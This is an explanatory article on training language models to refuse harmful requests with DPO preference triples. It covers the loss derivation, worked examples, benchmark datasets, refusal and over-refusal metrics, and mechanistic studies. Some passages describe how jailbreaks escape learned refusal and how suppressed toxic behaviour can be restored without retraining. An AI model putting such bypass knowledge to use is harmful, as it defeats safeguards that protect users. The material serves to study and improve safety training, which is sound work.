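# Safety tuning with preference triples: training refusal on preferred and rejected responses

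## What is a preference triple, and where does refusal sit in a deployed model?

Safety tuning with preference triples trains a language model to refuse harmful requests. A preference triple consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. In a typical safety triple, the prompt asks for something harmful, the preferred response declines, and the rejected response complies. Training on these triples changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, so that refusals become more probable relative to compliant answers. The usual training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap in probability between the two responses without a separate model to score them.

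A developer can also get refusals without changing the weights, by writing an instruction into the model's input or by putting a filter around the model. Much of the interest in triples comes from the hope that a refusal trained into the weights will be harder for users to bypass through prompting than a written instruction.

### Tokens, probabilities and the order of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. These step-by-step probabilities also fix the probability of a complete response, because they multiply. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens,

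$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<l}$ is the part of the response before token $l$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion. Any particular long refusal is therefore very improbable in absolute terms, which is why training methods work with logarithms (the product becomes a sum) and compare responses with each other.

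*Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), which proposes an alternative to DPO, describes the standard order of training as three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text and acquires general knowledge, including knowledge that could do harm. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts $x$ with good answers $y$, and training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to make the model more likely to produce those answers. The third stage is preference training on triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response to the prompt and $y^-$ the rejected one. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model, the baseline for measuring how far preference training has moved the probabilities.

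Some pipelines now add a stage after DPO. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026).

### Three places for refusal

In a deployed system, refusal can come from the system prompt, from the weights or from a separate filter.

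The system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. An operator can write "do not help with fraud" there and change the wording a minute later. But the instruction is only text in the same token stream as the user's message, so the user can try to override it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without a system prompt.

When refusal is trained into the weights, the model is very likely to decline a harmful request even if the operator gave no instruction about it. But mistakes are slower to fix, because if the model refuses too much, the developer usually has to retrain it.

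A filter is a second model that checks the user's input, the answer or both, and blocks what it labels unsafe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses several of these guard models as baselines, including Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. A filter works with any model and doesn't change it, but adds computation to every message. It runs as part of the operator's service, so it offers no protection when someone else runs the main model's weights.

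Operators can combine all of these. For example, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares refusal rates for base and SFT models, each with and without a guard, and for DPO models.

A developer can also use a system prompt to produce refusals, then train the model's weights on them. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for Index-1.9B-Chat, a small Chinese and English model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The team used a system prompt to make the SFT model refuse unsafe requests, then used those refusals as the preferred responses in DPO triples. They had also tried refusals written by people. The SFT model assigned these a low probability, and by the team's account, training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose earlier abilities. The published evaluation covers writing, knowledge and reasoning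 but gives no refusal rates, so this comparison rests on the team's description.

### One triple in full

Suppose a user wants help with a scam letter. A triple for that request could look like this:

- Prompt: Write a letter telling pensioners that they have won a prize and must pay a fee to collect it.
- Preferred response: I can't help with this letter, because it would trick people out of their money. I could help you warn people about letters like it. A genuine prize doesn't require a payment up front, and anyone who receives such a letter should ignore the contact details in it and speak to their bank or a relative before doing anything else.
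- Rejected response: a finished and persuasive letter of the kind requested.

SFT could use the prompt and the preferred response alone. It would raise the probability of that refusal and, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, slightly lower the total probability of the others. But the SFT loss doesn't single out the scam letter as the response that should become less likely. Including the letter as the rejected response adds that information. Training can then act on the difference between declining and complying, while much of what the two responses share (the language, the polite register, the topic of prize letters) cancels out.

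Good evidence from outside safety training suggests that a bad example can carry information that a good example lacks. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, a development model with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.3 on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Further SFT on answers from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with each of the same answers paired with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, raised it to 72.9. None of these tests measured refusal, so the result supports training on contrasting answers in general but doesn't show whether it improves safety.

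People who compare two answers may favour the harmful one, as Cherednichenko and Klypa point out, and a triple built on that choice would train the model to prefer harmful answers. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, handles this with a separate safety label on each response. It swaps the two responses when only the preferred one is unsafe and discards the triple when both are.

Developers also build triples for harmless prompts, in which the preferred response helps and the rejected response refuses. These triples are meant to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

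### From human comparisons to open pipelines

Preference data was used for safety training before DPO. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people compare pairs of model responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the comparisons to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high scores. This approach, known as RLHF, works, but Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, describe it as complex, computationally heavy and sometimes unstable. DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the language model directly on the triples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

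Open developers adopted DPO quickly. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues name Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Tülu 3, all from 2024, among the models trained with DPO or a variant, and say that preference datasets of that generation often had millions of examples. Safety was one subject among many in these datasets. For OLMo 2, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the Allen Institute built 378,341 pairs by sampling responses from a pool of 20 models and having GPT-4o grade them. The best-scoring response became the preferred one and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one, so "rejected" means only that a response scored lower. The same paper found that the model learned in this DPO stage to comply with some harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distractor.

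Olmo 3 still has safety prompts in its DPO data. They make up 26,671 of the 259,922 prompts for the Instruct models, which answer directly, and 11,881 of the 200,000 for the Think models, which write out their reasoning first. The data for the final reinforcement learning stage covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Many of the DPO pairs again set Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, so the rejected response comes from a weaker model and may be perfectly safe. *Olmo 3* also gives a combined safety score after each stage, where higher is better:

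| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The DPO stage changed safety scores by between -3.2 and +1.9 points. The Instruct models already had most of their safety after SFT, which used about 110,000 safety prompts. These scores give little reason to think that DPO produced most of the models' safety, though they do not isolate the effect of the safety triples, since roughly nine tenths of the DPO data was not about safety.

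NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) goes back to training a reward model on the triples for an RLHF stage, instead of using DPO for this part of the recipe. The triples pair a safe response with an unsafe one for harmful prompts, and a proper answer with an over-refusal for safe prompts.

Most 2026 work that applies DPO specifically to refusal uses small models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) adds multilingual safety training to existing models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using SFT and then DPO. In a process close to the textbook method, the model being trained answers each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yields a triple if those answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer.

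DPO does not always teach a model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts at DPO on a 1-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt the training metrics were almost perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. Sixteen prompts is a very small test, but zero refusals suggests that the attempt failed. The developers turned to safety SFT instead.

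Cherednichenko and Klypa call the methods behind closed commercial models largely undisclosed, so the documented uses of safety triples are in open models.

### How researchers measure refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that receive an unsafe answer. Researchers report it even for plain harmful requests, which contain no attack. Other tests add a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so each rate is of little use without the other.

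Both rates depend on the judge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to label answers as safe or unsafe, then had five people check its labels on 1,000 requests. Excluding cases the people marked as uncertain, its labels matched theirs 77.67% of the time on average, slightly more than the 75.48% agreement among the people themselves. A gap of a few points between two studies with different judges may therefore come from the judges rather than the models.

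Broken output causes another problem, because nonsense is rarely unsafe. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Llama 3.1 with a very low beta, the DPO setting that controls how far the model moves from the reference model, its answers became so poor that its ASR was uninformative. Simple refusal detectors are an even narrower measure. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses one that checks the first 400 characters of a response for fixed patterns, and states that this measures refusal behaviour rather than safety.

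A handful of datasets recur throughout this literature:

| Dataset | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Prompts with two responses each, and separate labels for helpfulness and safety | Training |
| AdvBench | 520 machine-written harmful instructions | ASR |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests with a standard framework for comparing attacks | ASR |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe requests sorted into fine-grained topics | ASR |
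| XSTest | Hand-written harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process, with unsafe prompts for contrast | Over-refusal |
| OR-Bench | A much larger machine-generated set of harmless prompts that look harmful, with a hard subset of about 1,000 | Over-refusal |

Training and test data sometimes overlap. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built their DPO dataset, Egida, from 2,949 harmful requests in nine public collections, including 520 from AdvBench and 307 from HarmBench. They kept the topics and attack styles in their own test set out of the training set. But someone who trains a model on all of Egida and then reports a low ASR on AdvBench has tested it on prompts from its training data.

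## How does training on triples turn into refusals?

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can optimise the same objective as RLHF by minimising one loss on the triples, because the language model can itself serve as the reward model. The experiments covered film-review sentiment, summaries and helpfulness in dialogue but did not measure refusal, so evidence about refusal has to come from later work.

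### Deriving the loss

Suppose that a function $r(x,y)$ gives every response a score, or reward, and that refusals of harmful requests score high. A model trained only to maximise the score could drift into odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

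Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses that the trained model generates. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when the trained model favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

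This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, makes it one. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and this new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which training cannot change. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

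$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model starts from the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales them to sum to 1. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses: a refusal with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1, and a compliant answer with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0. With a beta of 1, the refusal's factor is about 2.7 and its probability rises to 0.40. The refusal's probability rises to 0.65 with a beta of 0.5, and to 0.9998 with a beta of 0.1.

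A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$ by summing over them, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. RLHF avoids the sum by using reinforcement learning to search for the best model. DPO makes $Z(x)$ cancel, which requires a link between rewards and preferences.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, provides the link. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ as

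$$p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{\exp r(x,y^+)}{\exp r(x,y^+)+\exp r(x,y^-)}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2.6 gives 0.93. Only the difference between the rewards matters.

Now take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

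Both responses in a triple answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical for both and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends only on the best model and the reference model. No separate reward model remains. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its weights so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible:

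$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each term $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, and the difference between the two rewards is the scaled margin. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and the same best model. Every family of reward functions related in this way contains one with the implicit form, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability.

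Safety triples don't fit these assumptions well. A developer who always marks the refusal as preferred is in effect recording a preference with probability one, which under Bradley–Terry requires an infinite difference in reward. The loss can always fall further if the gap widens, so training has no natural stopping point. Cherednichenko and Klypa raise a more practical objection, arguing that training rarely converges, so the path the gradient takes matters more than the optimum in the derivation.

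### What one update does

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The software works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. For DPO the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,(g^+-g^-)\,\big]$$

Descent subtracts the gradient, so the leading minus sign drops out of the update. The remaining factors work as follows:

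- $g^+=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ is the direction of weight change that makes the preferred response more likely. The update moves along it.
- $g^-=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ is the same for the rejected response. The minus sign in front of it makes the update move the other way.
- $w=\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+))$ is the gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.
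- $\beta$ multiplies the whole update, and it also sits inside the implicit rewards.

(Readers who check the algebra should follow the main text of *Direct Preference Optimization*, since its appendix swaps the two responses in the gradient weight.)

The gradient weight in DPO is important because it makes the push from a triple fade once the triple has a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method without this weight, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When summarizing Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated a single word until the end. They attribute this to lowering the log-probability of rejected responses without constraint.

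A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. At the first token where the two responses differ, DPO pushes up the logit of the preferred token, pushes down the logit of the rejected token by the same amount, and applies no direct push to any other logit.

Suppose that, for the scam letter, a model opens with "I" (leading to "I can't help"), "Dear" or "Sure" with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Raising the logit of "I" by 1 and lowering that of "Dear" by 1 changes these to 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. "Sure" also becomes more likely because it receives some of the probability taken from "Dear", even though it too probably leads to a scam letter. With a shift of 3 in each direction, the probabilities become 0.86, 0.01 and 0.13, so the refusal is now the likely opening. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the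 rest of the refusal tends to follow.

### One batch, step by step

The code in *Direct Preference Optimization* needs only a few lines for the loss. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of triples (the default batch size is 64) and join each prompt to its preferred response and, separately, to its rejected response.
2. Run the current model on all of these texts and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt. This gives $\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$ for each triple.
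3. Do the same with the frozen reference model. Its values never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them.
4. For each triple, subtract the reference model's gap between the two responses from the current model's gap, and multiply by beta. The result is the scaled margin.
5. Take $-\log\sigma$ of each margin and average over the batch.
6. Compute the gradient for the current model only, and update its weights.

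The default beta is 0.1. The default learning rate, or step size, is one millionth, and the software increases it gradually to that value over the first 150 steps. During training, the model only assigns probabilities to existing responses and doesn't generate any text. DPO therefore takes much less computation than reinforcement learning, but it also doesn't check what the model would now write.

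### A worked example

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of -20 to the refusal in a triple and -10 to the compliant answer, and beta is 0.1. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios and the scaled margin are zero. The loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(0)=0.5$.

After training, the refusal stands at -14 and the compliant answer at -30. The refusal has risen by 6 and the compliant answer has fallen by 20, so

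$$\text{scaled margin}=0.1\times\big[(-14+20)-(-30+10)\big]=0.1\times 26=2.6$$

The loss is now $-\log\sigma(2.6)\approx 0.072$ and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-2.6)\approx 0.069$, so this triple pushes the model's weights about a seventh as hard as it did at the start.

Now suppose that training had ended at -25 and -41 instead. The refusal has fallen by 5 and the compliant answer by 31. The difference is again 26, and every number that the loss uses is the same:

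| Point in training | Refusal | Compliant answer | Scaled margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (equal to the reference model) | -20 | -10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Partway | -16 | -14 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| End, refusal more likely | -14 | -30 | 2.6 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| End, refusal less likely | -25 | -41 | 2.6 | 0.072 | 0.069 |

A refusal at -14 is about 400 times as probable as under the reference model, while one at -25 is about 150 times less probable. The loss constrains the gap between the two responses, not the level of either. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by rewriting the loss as the current model's gap minus the reference model's gap. The reference gap is constant, so minimising the loss means maximising the current gap, and lowering the probability of the rejected response is enough to widen it.

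In the partway row, the loss has nearly halved, yet the compliant answer is still about seven times as likely as the refusal. This is because DPO's loss measures improvement from the starting point, and this triple started with a log-probability gap of 10 in favor of the compliant answer.

The two responses also have a combined probability of only about 0.0045% at the start. The rest belongs to other refusals, other compliant answers and everything else the model might write, and the loss has no term for any of it. When both log-probabilities fall, probability has to move to those other responses. Cho and colleagues saw both fall when they trained a model with half a billion parameters on general preference data, though they chose a deliberately harsh setting of 100 passes over a small sample. This effect, known as likelihood displacement, also occurs in refusal training, where *Unintentional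 Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that it could make a model refuse less often.

According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), making an already improbable rejected response even less likely concentrates probability on the responses the model was already most likely to give, and this effect grows stronger late in DPO training. Whether this makes the model safer depends on whether those responses are refusals.

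### What the reference model and beta control

Without a reference model, the loss in the example would start from the raw gap of -10, which gives a scaled margin of -1, a loss of 1.313 and a gradient weight of 0.73. A triple whose prompt the model already refused would start with a smaller weight. Subtracting the reference model's gap makes every triple start at a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, whether or not the model already refused the prompt.

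If the developer doesn't have the SFT model that generated the responses, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses first, then using it as both the reference model and the starting point for DPO. They did this for their dialogue experiment, which used Anthropic's comparison data. The extra step makes the reference model's probabilities match the data better. In refusal training, it also trains the model on the preferred refusals before any rejected responses are introduced, so a fair test of DPO has to compare the final model with that SFT model, not the original model.

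Beta decides how far the gap must widen before a triple stops pushing. The same change of 26 in the gap looks very different under different settings:

| Beta | Scaled margin after a change of 26 | Loss | Gradient weight | Change needed for a margin of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.572 | 0.435 | 260 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.072 | 0.069 | 26 |
| 1 | 26 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.6 |

With a small beta, the training signal from the triples stays nearly as strong as at the start, and the model can move very far from the reference model. With a large beta, the signal weakens early. In the example, a beta of 1 would bring the loss down to 0.072 after the gap had changed by only 2.6, to -7.4. The compliant answer would still be about 1,600 times as likely as the refusal. A large beta can therefore preserve the unsafe behaviour that the developer wanted to remove.

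Beta also multiplies the gradient, but a small beta does little to slow training in practice. Common optimisers, such as the RMSprop used in the original paper, rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients.

Rafailov and colleagues compared beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 on film-review sentiment. They measured reward and KL divergence throughout training, and DPO achieved a higher reward than reinforcement learning at every level of divergence. They used 0.5 for summaries but acknowledged that they had barely tuned it. In safety training, Cherednichenko and Klypa report that the collapse in answer quality on Llama 3.1 occurred at a beta of 0.01. They cite earlier work in which DPO performed best near 0.1 and worse at around 0.01 and at 1 or more. The default is therefore a sensible starting value, but developers still need to test it on their own model.

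Beta controls drift much more loosely than the derivation suggests. In RLHF, the penalty averages over the responses that the model currently generates, so drift anywhere in its output increases the penalty. DPO has no such term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its constraint as only implicit, through the reference model's presence in the loss. The loss compares the two models only on the two responses in each triple, and the worked example shows that even those two can move together without raising the loss. Consistent with this, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that changing beta in DPO did not predictably limit how far the model drifted. Their finding agrees with earlier theoretical work by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues and is one of the motives for replacement losses.

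### How refusal reaches prompts outside the training set

DPO can teach a model to refuse prompts that aren't in the dataset because the same weights produce every answer. An update that makes one refusal more likely changes the probabilities of all responses to all prompts. For small steps, a short calculation gives the size of these changes.

Let $g(x)$ be the direction of weight change that widens the gap between refusing and complying on prompt $x$:

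$$g(x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{compliance}\mid x)$$

One DPO step on a triple with prompt $x$ changes the weights by $\eta\beta w\,g(x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ the gradient weight. The gap on a different prompt $x'$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{gap}(x')\approx\eta\,\beta\,w\;g(x')\cdot g(x)$$

The dot product multiplies the two directions weight by weight and adds the results. It is large and positive if the same weight changes would produce a refusal on both prompts, close to zero if the prompts depend on unrelated weight changes, and negative if a change that helps on one prompt hurts on the other.

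A toy model with two weights shows the consequences. The numbers are invented, and $\eta\beta w$ is 0.01:

| Prompt | Direction $g$ | Dot product with the training prompt | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the scam letter (training prompt) | (3, 1) | 10 | +0.10 |
| Write a fraudulent email from a bank | (2, 1) | 7 | +0.07 |
| Explain how to recognise a scam letter | (2, -1) | 5 | +0.05 |
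| Ask for the scam letter in a language missing from the training data | (-1, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Training on the letter request also makes the model more likely to refuse to write the fraudulent email, although that request was not in the dataset. The model also becomes more likely to refuse the harmless question about recognising scams, which is how over-refusal can arise. The training has no effect on how likely the model is to refuse the same harmful request in another language. A developer can try to correct the over-refusal by adding triples in which the helpful answer is preferred, and the language gap by adding triples in that language.

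*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, gives a fuller version of this calculation for ordinary training on one prompt and one answer. It expresses the change in a prediction as the product of three parts: how the model turns logits into probabilities on the new prompt, how strongly the shared weights couple that prompt to the training prompt (the empirical neural tangent kernel), and how large the error is on the training example. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same approach to DPO triples in models that process images as well as text.

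The DPO loss does not require the model to refuse new prompts. It contains only the prompts in the dataset, so a model that refuses those and complies with every other harmful request could reach the same loss as one that refuses all of them. Whether refusal spreads depends on what the model learned before DPO. If pre-training and SFT left it with a common internal representation of harmful requests, one update can increase refusal across many of them. If not, each kind of request may need its own triples. In its analysis of DPO, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* assumes that the influence between different training examples is small enough to ignore when the dataset is diverse. This simplification applies to single updates, and small influences can accumulate over thousands of steps, but it gives no reason to expect strong transfer between dissimilar prompts.

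Triples can also interfere with each other. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that adding triples can lower the probability of a preferred response. This happens when the same response is rejected elsewhere in the dataset, but it can also happen when the preferences are unrelated. Safety datasets can easily contain the first kind of conflict, because the same stock refusal may be preferred for harmful prompts and rejected for harmless ones. The updates then push its probability in opposite directions wherever the model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt well. Refusals that mention the specific request should reduce the conflict, since the preferred and rejected refusals then have fewer words in common.

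Experiments on how well DPO generalises have had mixed results, and most don't test refusal. Rafailov and colleagues took models trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the reference summary 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. They called this initial evidence and left open how well DPO generalises more broadly.

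Later work tested whether the implicit reward ranks new pairs of responses correctly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, it consistently did worse than a separately trained reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) held the data, the loss and the underlying language model constant and changed only how the reward was computed. The implicit version often did worse when the wording changed, and sometimes on familiar data too. Ranking two given responses is a different task from writing a refusal, so these results can't predict a refusal rate. They do suggest that what DPO learns depends more on particular words than what a separate reward model learns, which is a concern because the same harmful request can be worded in many ways.

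The Brazilian Portuguese model refused nothing despite near-perfect training metrics, so a low loss doesn't establish that a model has learned to refuse. The refusals may not have transferred to new prompts, or training may have widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses without making refusal the likely answer, even on the training prompts. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer has to have the trained model write its own answers to both training prompts and new ones.

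## What changes inside the model?

DPO appears to work by changing many weights very slightly. The parts of the model that produce the unwanted behaviour stay in place, but the prompts that used to activate them now do so less strongly. The most detailed evidence concerns toxic language, which is easier to trace through a model than refusal.

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the token's own numbers. All these intermediate numbers are activations, which the model computes afresh for every prompt, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

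$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_i(h)\,v_i$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $v_i$ is a vector of weights of neuron $i$, and $m_i(h)$ is that neuron's activation. If $v_i$ makes swear words more likely, training can reduce swearing by changing $v_i$ or by keeping $m_i(h)$ low.

### Toxic language after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this choice in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Next they built 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences and trained the model on them with DPO. In each pair, the preferred response was an ordinary continuation and the rejected response was a toxic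 one.

After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The weights barely changed. Every part of the model, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means an identical direction). Small changes across the earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity score back to 0.458 without retraining the model, so DPO had bypassed the capability rather than removed it.

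Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the capability remains but find that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity. In four original models, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO itself lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, the toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with the largest share in GPT-2 medium.

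The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and almost as far in the other two. This test slightly overstates how well the explanation works, because it leaves out the shifts towards toxicity. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other kinds of preference: DPO changes which components favour the preferred response, and components that work against that response can weaken but persist.

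Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because training penalises distance from the reference model, though DPO does so only implicitly.

### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

A model can avoid toxic language by shifting its activations in much the same way on every prompt. Refusal is harder, because the model has to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), using a small model and an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some material, and its safety depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with a special token that stood for refusal.

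SFT, DPO and unlearning (which here directly lowers the probability of unsafe answers) all made small changes to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs. The changes moved these inputs towards the null space of the weights, the directions that a weight matrix maps to zero, so little of the request reached the next step of the computation. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the activations. Simulated jailbreaks landed closer to the safe cluster, so the learned change hardly affected them and the model carried out the unsafe task.

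Jain and colleagues used similar analyses to compare the base Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with their official chat versions. Meta didn't train those chat versions with DPO alone, so the evidence about DPO in particular comes from the experiments with the artificial language.

Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. However, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites later work that found several directions.

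The mathematics of DPO suggests one way in which triples could strengthen such a direction. For two candidate next tokens $a$ and $b$ after the same text, *MetaSteer* (2026) gives the identity

$$\log\pi(a\mid x)-\log\pi(b\mid x)=h(x)\cdot(e_a-e_b)$$

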